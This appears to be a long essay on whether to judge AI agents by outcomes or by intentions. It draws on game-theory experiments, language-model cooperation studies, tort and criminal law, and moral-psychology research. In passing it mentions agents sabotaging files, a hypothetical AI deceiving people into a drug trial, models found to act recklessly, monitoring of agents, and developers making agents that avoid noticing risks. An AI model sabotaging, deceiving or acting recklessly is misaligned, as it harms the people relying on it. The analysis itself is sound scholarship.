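To use the rule in real games, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained some neural networks to play selfishly and others to play for the good of both players. They then simulated many games to estimate the rewards to expect at each point. They based the threshold partly on the rewards two cooperators would get in an unlucky game, so that chance alone would seldom trigger retaliation.

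In Fishery, one of their games, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3. Both agents therefore do better if they leave the young fish alone, but each is tempted to catch everything. The outcome-based agent kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

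Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong to compare their agent with one that inspects its partner's actions. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so both do best if nobody scores. The inspecting agent estimates how much its partner stands to gain from each uncooperative move and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a limit, the agent defects for long enough to cancel the gain. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this strategy intention-based because it responds to a move's expected consequences before they happen, although it does not infer what the partner wants.

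They also tried a version in which each goal made the other player lose 20 points one time in ten and none otherwise, so the average loss was still 2 points.

| Game and strategy | Points against a copy of itself | Points against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain loss:** outcome-based | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Certain loss:** inspects actions | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
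| **Certain loss:** always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| **Rare, larger loss:** outcome-based | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Rare, larger loss:** inspects actions | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| **Rare, larger loss:** always cooperates | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |

When every goal caused a loss, the outcome-based agent did about as well as the one that inspected actions, and it needed much less computation. When losses were rare, defectors could exploit it, and its partners did better by defecting. A defector could score ten goals and still have about a one-in-three chance of having caused its partner no loss. These games lasted 1,000 time steps. A longer game would give the losses more time to show up, but a buyer may not place enough orders for that to happen.

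The rule also offers no general protection against a partner that wants to destroy value, because retaliation works by making defection unprofitable, and a rival's saboteur might accept a loss to ruin the buyer. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about outcomes with evidence about intentions.

### Language models with long memories

Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent reduces its whole history to one number. A language model usually reads its history as text, and a long record of bad events can affect it differently. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds the players could see from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models, all much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

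In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two rounds visible and 21 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed high once some history was visible.

The history's content seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in a game about trust, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100 per cent when it gave only its decision. As histories grew, the models used fewer words about trust and cooperation in their reasoning, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. Training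 one model on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation in all four games.

This is only indirect evidence about outcome-based retaliation. The players saw each other's past choices, and the experiment added no accidents that would make results differ from choices, so judging by intentions or by outcomes would have meant working from much the same record. The results do suggest that a language model with a long list of past harms may keep retaliating when a fixed threshold would let its partner recover. If so, an AI that judges by outcomes might do better to average them than to reread every loss.

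### Making whoever causes the harm pay

The legal counterpart of judging by outcomes is strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it, whatever their intention and however careful they were. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains the economic reason for it. If a precaution costs $x$ and leaves a probability $p(x)$ of an accident that does harm $h$, the expected cost to everyone is

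$$x + p(x)\,h$$

A party that pays for all the harm it causes bears this total cost itself, so it gains by choosing the precautions that minimize it. The invented figures below illustrate this for a supplier whose bad files cost the buyer $40,000.

| Precaution | Cost per order | Chance of a ruined batch | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 2% | $800 | $800 |
| One check | $50 | 0.25% | $100 | $150 |
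| Two checks | $250 | 0.05% | $20 | $270 |

A supplier that pays for every ruined batch will check each file once. The court only has to establish the harm and who caused it, not which checks were possible, which ones the supplier made, or what anyone was thinking.

Judging by outcomes is especially useful when a judge cannot see the precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a developer can train its agent to notice garbled lines without a marketplace learning about it. Under strict liability, the developer still benefits because it pays for fewer ruined batches.

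Strict liability also affects how often people do risky things. Suppose an order is worth only $120 before the costs in the table, and the supplier captures all of this through its price. With one check, the order's total cost is $150, which is more than it is worth. A supplier that pays for all harm will turn it down. One that pays only when it has been careless will check the file for $50, keep $70 and leave the buyer with an expected loss of $100. A buyer that knew the risk would refuse that price, but one that underestimated it might not.

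The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victim can also take precautions, because a buyer that expects full compensation has no reason to test a file before cutting the metal. Courts can refuse compensation to careless victims, but then they have to judge the victim's conduct, which makes strict liability less simple.

Courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. They also generally require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues against this second requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If he is right, dangerous uses of AI agents should not be exempt from strict liability just because many companies adopt them.

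Legal scholars disagree about whether AI developers should face strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours it, partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He adds that strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new safety measures, while a duty of reasonable care would only require established ones. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it was careless, because that rule takes more account of the benefits AI brings to others. He also warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm, but it may also give them a reason not to create evidence that could help someone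 sue.

### Bad luck and near misses

A judge that looks only at outcomes treats a network fault like sabotage, which seems unfair to an honest supplier. A defender of this approach can reply that paying for a loss need not imply blame, that somebody has to bear the $40,000 loss, and that the supplier can insure against it. In the example above, insurance priced at the expected loss would cost a supplier that checks once about $100 per order. Shavell shows that insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe precautions and price the policy accordingly. This reply works well for financial penalties but is less convincing for other sanctions, such as suspension, which insurance does not reverse.

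The philosopher David Lewis (1989) offered a different defence of judging agents by outcomes when they knowingly do wrong. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, he imagines two equally malicious men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Dee kills his victim and gets the death penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis asks, as Hart did, why luck should lighten the sentence.

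He first imagines an open lottery in which a court sentences everyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death that they imposed on their victim. A man who imposed an 80 per cent risk draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one. Lewis then changes the lottery one step at a time. An official draws the straws before the trial, and winners receive a short prison sentence instead of going free. Next, a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the real victim dies, which is how courts already treat Dee and Dum. Lewis argues that none of these changes makes the punishment less just, so the existing practice is as fair as the open lottery.

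The last version has a practical advantage, because the court does not have to calculate the risk. If buyers' software misses nine in ten altered files, a marketplace that sanctions only successful sabotage exposes each saboteur to a 90 per cent chance of the full sanction, even if the marketplace does not know the figure.

It is harder to settle whether any such lottery is fair. People often accept a lottery as equal treatment when they must assign a burden they cannot divide. But equally guilty people seem to deserve equal suffering, and here the court chooses to let chance decide how much each one suffers. Lewis thought the lottery's defenders had the better arguments, but still doubted that it was just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

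Even if the lottery is fair, it does not justify punishing accidents, because everyone who enters it has already knowingly and wrongfully put someone at risk. The judge must therefore establish what the agent knew before letting the result set the punishment. The lottery may also protect people poorly. If two saboteurs are copies of the same model, suspending only the one that succeeded leaves an equally dangerous copy running.

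This problem arises for near misses in general. If the only aim is deterrence, a judge can often leave them unpunished. As Lewis points out, attackers do not choose separately whether to succeed, so punishing successful attacks deters attempts as well. A saboteur that succeeds nine times in ten and must pay $40,000 for each success expects to pay $36,000 for each file it alters. To allow for harm that it fails to trace, a judge can follow Shavell's rule and set the penalty at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If each ruined batch does $40,000 of harm and a marketplace traces only one in four, it should charge $160,000 for each one it traces.

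However, a buyer that wants to predict what will happen next has to consider near misses, because failed sabotage is as much a warning as successful sabotage. A marketplace could penalize dangerous acts that cause no harm, but it would then be judging conduct rather than outcomes.

### When several agents contribute

Suppose one company's agent converts a file, another's checks it, and a bad file gets past both. If the marketplace splits the $40,000 loss equally between the companies, each may take too little care. A precaution that costs $300 and cuts the chance of a ruined batch by one percentage point saves $400 in expected harm. But a company that pays half the loss saves only $200, so it will skip the precaution.

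Shavell shows that the problem disappears if the injurers act together, as they would if one company ran both agents and paid for the whole loss. If they act independently, each has the right incentive only if it faces the full $40,000. A marketplace could fine both companies the full amount, but collecting the loss twice might drive them out of worthwhile business. Negligence works better here because a company that expects the other to be careful knows it would bear the whole loss if it alone were careless.

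Sometimes the judge does not know what caused a loss. Suppose the supplier's agent ruins one batch in a hundred and unrelated network faults ruin two. If the supplier had to pay only when its agent was more likely than not to be responsible, it would never pay. Under proportional liability, which Shavell describes, the supplier instead pays a third of the loss each time a batch is ruined. Over a hundred batches, its three payments of about $13,333 add up to $40,000, which equals the harm its agent causes. This gives the supplier the right incentive, provided the judge knows how often each cause ruins a batch.

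The threshold rule has a similar weakness. A buyer that tracks only its overall rewards can see that they have fallen, but not which supplier is responsible.

### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability also depends on the responsible party being able to pay. If the supplier in the earlier example owns only $2,000, checking a file once reduces its expected payment from $40 to $5. The check costs $50, so the supplier will skip it, even though it would prevent $700 of expected harm. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. It could be severe for AI agents, which normally own nothing.

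One remedy is to charge someone who controls the agent and has more money, such as its operator or developer. A marketplace can also require suppliers to hold a minimum amount of money, though this may exclude small suppliers whose work is worth the risk. Another option is compulsory insurance, which according to Shavell works well if insurers can observe precautions and base premiums on them. If they cannot, full insurance weakens the incentive to take care.

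Even a rich developer could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, when a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could have happened. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial and causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. The ordinary damages are $10 million. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. Weil would also require developers of potentially dangerous systems to carry insurance, with more coverage for more capable systems.

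Such a penalty would not depend only on the outcome, because the $2 billion is for harm that did not happen. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil admits this would be very difficult, but argues that regulators would face the same problem earlier and with less information. Existing law also generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil expects this would be hard to prove in most cases of AI harm, and he wants courts or legislatures to drop the requirement.

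Weil also accepts that his proposal works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, because developers would then have little reason to expect the extra penalties. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the fact is not enough, and that governments or independent experts need the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

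## The case for judging conduct against a standard of care

A supplier's agent that sends a file of measurements without checking it takes the same risk whether the buyer ends up with scrap or perfect parts. People who favour a standard of care think a judge should respond to that risk by comparing what the agent did with what a reasonable agent would have done on the same evidence. On this view, an agent that skips the check is at fault even if its file arrives intact, and an agent that checks properly is not at fault even if a network error then ruins the batch.

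### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) make a legal argument for this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They write that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, and they worry that this could put the use of AI beyond the reach of the law. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a politician, perhaps nobody had that state of mind.

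Ayres and Balkin suggest two solutions that courts already use. A court can presume that an agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can measure the agent's behaviour against a standard and ignore its actual intentions. In the defamation case, they would ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, testing the model and filtering its output. Where a human doing the same job would face a stricter standard than negligence, such as strict liability or a trustee's very high duty of care, they would apply that standard to the AI too, so that nobody could lower their duties by handing the work to a machine.

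They also think the best reason for courts to consider a person's state of mind is to protect human liberty, since people who fear punishment for innocent remarks may keep quiet. A program has no liberty to lose, but the people who run it do, and a supplier that expects heavy fines for honest errors may withdraw a useful agent. So the argument removes one reason for leniency but doesn't settle how strict the standard should be.

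Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that the law has never needed human-like intentions. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and enforce contracts according to what the parties' words and actions conveyed. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes mental states that are inherently about something from "derived" intentionality, which outsiders attribute to a system. Gervais and Nay think this distinction matters little in law, because a company's intentions are also derived. They would treat an AI agent's behaviour as intentional wherever that helps courts assign responsibility.

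They also ran an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a web server with a login system despite missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. Courts often treat such persistence in people as a sign of purpose.

The trials show that an agent can keep pursuing a goal it was given. They are weaker evidence about the supplier's agent, which was given the task of delivering a file and may or may not have also intended the buyer to lose money. Three of the five factors that Gervais and Nay would have courts consider do not concern goals: whether a system invites people to rely on it, whether anybody can explain its behaviour, and how risky its setting is. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would make humans answer for the harm. The two sides therefore disagree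 less about who should be liable than about whether an agent's goals are worth investigating. An AI agent could have intentions in the causal sense that Ward and colleagues define, but if a judge cannot reliably discover them, a standard of care might still be the better rule.

### From purpose to no fault

The *Model Penal Code* recognises four grades of fault. The table applies them to the corrupted file and adds the case of no fault.

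| Grade | Rough definition | The supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It acts in order to cause the harm | It alters the measurements so that the buyer will need replacements |
| Knowledge | It is aware that the harm is practically certain | It sees that vital measurements are garbled, but sends the file to meet a deadline |
| Recklessness | It consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It knows that its converter often garbles such files, and skips the check |
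| Negligence | It should have been aware of such a risk | It never considers that the conversion might have gone wrong |
| No fault | None of these | It converts and checks the file properly, and a network fault damages it |

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. This is a criminal standard, but ordinary civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

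These grades deal better with the agent that notices the garbled lines and sends the file anyway. It does not intend the loss under the causal definition, but the grades place it just below the saboteur. Where negligence is enough for an offence, proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose is also enough. A marketplace that penalises all carelessness can therefore fine the supplier once it sees in a log that the supplier's agent skipped a necessary check, without deciding whether the agent was malicious, reckless or inattentive.

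### A program that assigns blame

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, described an early program that makes judgements of this sort. They wanted computer characters, such as the soldiers in a military training simulator, to judge events as people would. The program has a description of the plans open to each character, and a record of what they did and said to each other. When something bad happens, it takes four steps:

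1. It finds the agent whose action caused the harm, or who tried to cause it and failed.
2. It checks whether a superior forced that agent to bring the harm about. If so, responsibility passes to the superior, and the program repeats the check one level up.
3. It rates responsibility as high if the responsible agent intended the harm, low if the agent did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear.
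4. It multiplies that rating by how bad the harm was.

The program handles foreseeability through rules about knowledge. It infers that an agent who intended a result must have foreseen it, and it normally assumes that agents know the ordinary effects of their actions. If an order leaves a choice of methods, only the effects that all the methods share count as forced. So when the supplier orders its agent to send the file by noon, the supplier is responsible for the loss if there is no time for a check, and the agent is responsible if there is.

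In one test, 27 people read a story about ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. Nineteen people blamed all ten marksmen, while three blamed only the one with the live bullets. The program also assigned blame to all ten, because it classified the other nine as having tried and failed. Across four versions of the story, its output matched the most common human answer three times and partly matched it once. A rival model by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which used causation and foresight but not intention, matched the most common answer once.

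A verdict that matches people's judgments can still be wrong, and the program has no step that checks whether an agent took care. It would give a low rating both to an agent that skipped its check and to one that checked properly but missed an error. People also seem to make distinctions that the program does not. In another of Mao and Gratch's tests, a company chairman backs a project that harms the environment. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated his blame at 3.0 on average when he had not foreseen the harm, and at 5.6 when he knew about it but cared only about profit. Even in the second case, two-thirds of participants thought he did not intend the harm. The program inferred the same, so its third step would assign him low responsibility. Foresight may not explain the whole difference between the ratings, because the second chairman ordered the project while the first only approved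 a request.

### How much care is enough

A judge that wants to include care needs to know how much of it to expect, and lawyers often begin with a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the loss $L$ if it did, and the burden $B$ of taking precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

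$$B < P \times L$$

Judge Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held that the company should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, when crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. He did not decide whether the same was required at night.

The earlier figures for the corrupted file show how the formula works. The first check costs $50 and lowers the chance of a ruined batch by 1.75 percentage points. A ruined batch would cost $40,000, so the check prevents $700 of expected harm, and a reasonable agent would make it. The second check costs another $200 but lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, which prevents $80 of expected harm. An agent that checks once has therefore taken enough care, even if this batch is ruined.

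The judge has to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. If the judge instead compared the $250 cost of both checks with the whole $800 risk of an unchecked file, it would wrongly require both. The answer also depends on what the agent could have known beforehand. If the agent knew that a bad file would cost the buyer more than $100,000, the second check would be worth making. If the file were Python code, which most models in the tests by Laban and colleagues handled without loss, even the first check might not be worth making.

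*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this view of negligence is open to debate, and that developers might argue that the benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer, outweigh even large risks. But $B$ is the cost of the precaution, so a cure for cancer counts against a $50 check only if the check would delay or prevent the cure.

A fault rule requires the judge to know more than strict liability does. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, points out that the authority must know the harm, how likely it was, and what the act was worth to the party that did it. But a mistake about the size of the penalty matters less under a fault rule, because anyone who meets the standard pays nothing. Suppose a marketplace charges $400,000 for each ruined batch, ten times the real loss. Under strict liability, the supplier will pay for a second check, which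 wastes $120 per order. Under a fault rule that requires one check, it will still check once. This advantage disappears if the marketplace uses the same wrong figure to decide how many checks to require.

### Sanctions for acts and sanctions for harm

A judge also has to decide when to respond to carelessness. A careless driver usually pays damages only after hurting somebody, but can get a speeding ticket on an empty road. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, calls damages a harm-based sanction and the ticket an act-based one. In principle, the two can deter equally well. If an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, an authority can charge $1,000 whenever the harm occurs or $100 whenever somebody does the act, and the expected cost per act is $100 either way.

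Harm-based sanctions work better when the authority knows less about the danger than the people it is judging. In Shavell's example of an exposed live wire, an authority that cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on the wire can wait and see whether anyone does. Waiting often takes less work as well, since most risky acts do no harm and then need no response. If the authority knows more than the people it is judging, it should act before harm occurs. A marketplace that has seen a million file conversions may know the risk better than a new supplier does, although it could also tell the supplier about the risk.

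One reason to judge conduct before any harm occurs is that a careless agent can avoid causing harm by luck. A supplier that never checks its files, and so has a 2 per cent chance of ruining each batch, still has a two-in-three chance of a clean record after 20 orders. A log of its actions would show the missing check on the first order.

Act-based sanctions also work on parties with little money. In Shavell's example, someone gains $50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A harm-based penalty deters that person only if they own at least $500, because they cannot lose more than they have. A $100 penalty that is certain to follow the act deters anyone who owns at least $50. The supplier with only $2,000 had too little to lose for strict liability to make it check its files, but it would start checking if the marketplace fined it $700 for each check it skipped.

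The contrast is greatest for rare catastrophes. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 each time, but a company worth $10 million expects to lose only $10, because it cannot pay more than it owns. It could easily afford a $1,000 charge per action. But it is hard to know that the chance is one in a million. After 100,000 actions there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong, and if the true risk were ten times smaller, the record would probably look the same. The judge would therefore have to rely on tests and analysis of how the disaster might happen.

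When sanctions would not work, Shavell recommends preventing the act, as a city does when it fences off a reservoir instead of trying to catch polluters. He dismisses putting a police officer in every car as absurdly expensive. Similar supervision is affordable for AI agents, as OpenAI showed by running a monitor over tens of millions of coding sessions.

### Who sets the standard

The legal site Lawfare explains that in ordinary negligence cases a jury usually decides what a reasonably prudent person would have done, while legislatures and agencies can set rules for well-defined situations such as traffic. Jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but few know what to expect of a careful file-conversion agent. Custom can help in an established trade, and Judge Hand thought it might settle whether a barge needed someone aboard at night. There is little custom for a new kind of agent,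 and the companies bound by the standard may be the ones creating it.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that an AI system is negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose humans convert 90 per cent of files and ruin 1 per cent of batches, while AI agents convert the rest and ruin 3 per cent. The combined rate is 1.2 per cent, so an agent that ruins 1.1 per cent passes. If AI agents later convert 90 per cent of files and ruin only 0.5 per cent of batches, while the human rate stays the same, the combined rate falls to 0.55 per cent and the same agent fails.

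The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that courts can apply it without understanding how an AI system works. But the standard applies to an agent's whole record of results, so it can't be used to determine whether the agent was careless with one particular file. It also lets an agent with an average record skip an easy check that would have made it much safer, and it is of little use for disasters too rare to have a measurable rate.

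Some proposals specify which precautions count as reasonable care. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard". For long-running agents, the standard includes points where the agent must get confirmation before acting, and logs detailed enough to show when it strayed from what its user had delegated. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes asking what a prudent expert developer would have built, and treating human oversight and robust safeguards as evidence of care. Auditors can check such features before anyone gets hurt. But a fixed list will be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others, and an agent can meet the logging requirement and still make a reckless decision.

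Enforcing the standard also requires someone to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), warns that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible for them. A marketplace could refuse to admit an agent until a person or company accepts responsibility for its conduct.

### What the agent knew

Judging conduct still requires considering part of the agent's mental state. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a finding like Anthropic's in 2026, that some Claude models had acted recklessly, depends partly on whether they were aware of it. Even negligence, under the *Model Penal Code*, depends partly on the circumstances known to the person.

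Knowledge is often easier to establish than desire, because it can leave traces in records. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes a company as reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable. A failed validation test could provide that evidence. A log might show that the converter returned a warning before the supplier's agent sent the file. The agent may still have missed the warning, since a model can overlook one line in a long input. A judge can still find the agent negligent if a reasonable agent would have noticed the line. The judge would need further evidence to find recklessness, such as the agent's reasoning or a change in its behaviour after the warning.

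What the agent wants can matter too. Suppose it has two versions of a measurement, both within the agreed tolerance, and picks one because it will make the buyer's parts wear out sooner. A careful agent might have sent either, so a judge that looks only at conduct would find nothing wrong.

Heavier penalties for awareness could also tempt developers to build agents that avoid noticing risks. The *Model Penal Code* partly guards against this by treating someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. An agent that never suspects anything would still escape that rule. A marketplace can remove much of the temptation by setting the penalty for negligence at the full expected harm. The supplier then owes $700 for a skipped check whether its agent ignored the warning or never read it.

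## The case for letting the purpose of the judgement decide

A marketplace fines a supplier $700 for skipping a check so that the supplier will check next time. A buyer stops ordering from the supplier to avoid another bad file, whether or not the supplier improves. Researchers who study cooperation call rewarding or punishing an agent to improve its behaviour "partner control", and deciding whether to deal with it again "partner choice". If the purpose of a judgement should decide how much intention and outcome count, these two responses need different evidence, and no single weighting is right for both.

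The view starts from Cushman's finding in *Crime and punishment* that people rely more on a person's state of mind when they judge how wrong an act was than when they set a punishment. Cushman also found that blame, like punishment, depends partly on the harm. The study used imaginary cases, but two later experiments used real money.

### Punishing and leaving

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) gave one player, the roller, $10 to divide with another, the responder. The roller chose one of three dice. On the selfish die, four of the six faces gave the roller everything, one split the money equally, and one gave everything to the responder. The fair die usually split the money equally, and the generous die usually gave it all to the responder. The choice of die therefore showed what the roller was trying to do, but any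 die could produce any result.

Responders decided in advance how to treat each of the nine combinations of die and result. They could raise or lower the roller's earnings by up to $9, at no cost to themselves. The researchers carried out these decisions in only one game in ten, so rollers had little reason to fear punishment, and a responder could take the choice of the fair die as a sign of real fairness.

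Results affected the responses more than intentions did. A selfish result lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with the fair die. The responders seem to have understood the dice, because 28 of the 30 used the odds to explain which die they expected the roller to choose.

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) compared punishing with leaving in a simpler game. The roller divided $4 using one of two dice. The selfish die gave the roller everything two times in three, and otherwise split the money equally. The fair die had the opposite odds. Thirty-one responders could add or take away up to $2, and the researchers applied their decisions one time in twelve. Another 31 chose whether to play a second round with the same roller or a new one.

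Among those who could add or take money, 14 of 31 considered the choice of die and 14 considered the result. Among those who could stay or leave, 24 of 31 considered the choice of die and 8 considered the result. The table shows how many in each group considered both.

| What the responder could do | Used intention only | Used result only | Used both | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or take money (three dice) | 0 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
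| Add or take money (two dice) | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Stay or leave (two dice) | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The contrast between punishing and leaving is less certain than it looks. Twelve responders used neither intentions nor results, and nine of them gave the roller the full $2 whatever happened, mostly because generosity cost them nothing. If all 12 are excluded, the two groups differ significantly in their use of results but not in their use of intentions, and the reverse is true if they are included. Both differences were significant whether or not such people were included only after Martin and Cushman added answers from the rollers, who had said what they would do as responders.

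The groups also played different numbers of rounds. In a pilot, responders who had to face the same roller again almost never rewarded or punished, because they feared retaliation. A buyer that still depends on a supplier may be just as reluctant to fine it, which is one reason to leave sanctions to a marketplace.

### Forecasts and lessons

Martin and Cushman explain the difference by the purpose of each response. Deciding whether to leave a partner requires a forecast, and in the dice game that forecast depends on the die the partner chose. If rollers choose the same die in the second round, a responder can expect $1.33 from a roller who chose the fair die, even if the first roll came up selfish, but only 67 cents from one who chose the selfish die. The responder can expect about $1.01 from a new roller, since roughly half of the rollers in this group chose each die. The responder should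 therefore stay only with rollers who chose the fair die.

The result adds nothing to this forecast because the responder can see the die. If the responder saw only the result, an equal split would raise the probability that the roller had chosen the fair die from 52 to 68 per cent, and a selfish result would lower it to 35 per cent. So a buyer choosing between suppliers whose intentions it cannot see should still use outcomes as evidence of what each supplier is like.

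Punishment, by contrast, is meant to change what the partner does. Someone who harms you may not know it, so Martin and Cushman regard an accident as a "teachable moment". For example, the supplier's agent might round measurements to the nearest millimetre because it does not know that the buyer needs finer ones. It has no bad intention to give up, so if the buyer responds only to bad intentions, the agent will go on rounding. From a penalty, it would at least learn that something needs to change.

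In the dice games, however, punishment had no useful lesson to teach the roller. A roller who chose the fair die and got a selfish result had already made the fairest choice available in the two-dice game, and punishment might make that roller less fair in future. Martin and Cushman accept this, and suggest that people punish mainly from a desire for retribution. They suggest this desire persists because punishment usually teaches partners something, even though it doesn't in cases like this one. Punishing out of a desire for retribution is quick. It is also hard to exploit, because if people punished only when they expected a partner to learn, a partner could escape punishment by refusing to learn.

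An AI judge can avoid this misfire by asking whether the supplier's agent could have done anything differently. It can also explain the problem. The agent or its operator can learn more from a message listing the garbled lines than from a fine, so the fine is useful mainly when they would otherwise ignore the message. Exploitation is still a risk, because a marketplace that waives penalties for agents that seem unable to learn gives developers a reason to make their agents seem that way.

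### Other explanations for punishing accidents

Many psychologists think that people punish accidents because of a bias. A bad result may upset people and make them harsher, or it may lead them to assume that whoever caused it meant harm. Martin and Cushman reply that a general bias should affect leaving as much as punishing. This is a reasonable argument against both explanations. There is further reason to doubt the second, since responders in the dice game could see what each roller had tried to do.

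A dislike of unequal payoffs is harder to rule out. Taking money from a roller who got everything makes the two players' earnings more equal, while switching to a new partner leaves the first round's earnings unchanged. A responder who cared only about equality would therefore react to results when punishing and ignore them when deciding whether to leave, which is roughly what responders did.

Cushman and colleagues had tested this explanation in their earlier experiment by making another group of rollers use a single die that made all three results equally likely. Responders still treated these rollers $2.17 worse after a selfish result than after an equal split, compared with $4.29 when rollers could choose a die. Concern for equality may therefore account for about half of the punishment for selfish results, but the other half appeared only when rollers had some control. Control made no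 such difference for generous results, so responders may have rewarded lucky rollers just to even out the payoffs.

The teaching account has to explain only the part of punishment that depends on control. It fits that part, but so does the simpler idea that people hold others responsible for whatever they partly control. Martin and Cushman say their study does not settle why outcomes matter more for punishment.

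### Blame, praise and being the victim

In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) compared blame with praise. Participants read short stories about harm or help, such as one about a woman who sprays insecticide that may poison her neighbour. They rated how intentional the act was, how much harm or help it did, and how much blame or praise the person deserved. In the table, a weight of 0.70 means that blame rose by 0.70 standard deviations when the intention rating rose by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary.

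| Judgement | Weight of intention | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Praise | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Blame, judging as a bystander | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Blame, judging as the victim | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The first two rows come from separate groups of more than 600 people each. The last two come from another 592 people, half of whom imagined being the victim.

Li and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to intentions when they praise because mistaken praise does little harm. That may be true between acquaintances, but in a marketplace a good rating brings orders, even to a saboteur. Examining the motives behind good results therefore matters more in a marketplace than it did for the study's participants.

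The results for victims fit poorly with the purpose view. The buyer is the victim of the bad file and must also decide whether to order again. If purpose set the weights, the buyer should look mainly at intentions, but people who imagined being the victim gave more weight to outcomes. They were asked about blame, not about leaving, so this does not contradict Martin and Cushman's result, but it does suggest that people's weights also depend on who suffered the loss. In a further experiment, bystanders relied less on intention when the harm was severe, although the purpose of their judgement was the same.

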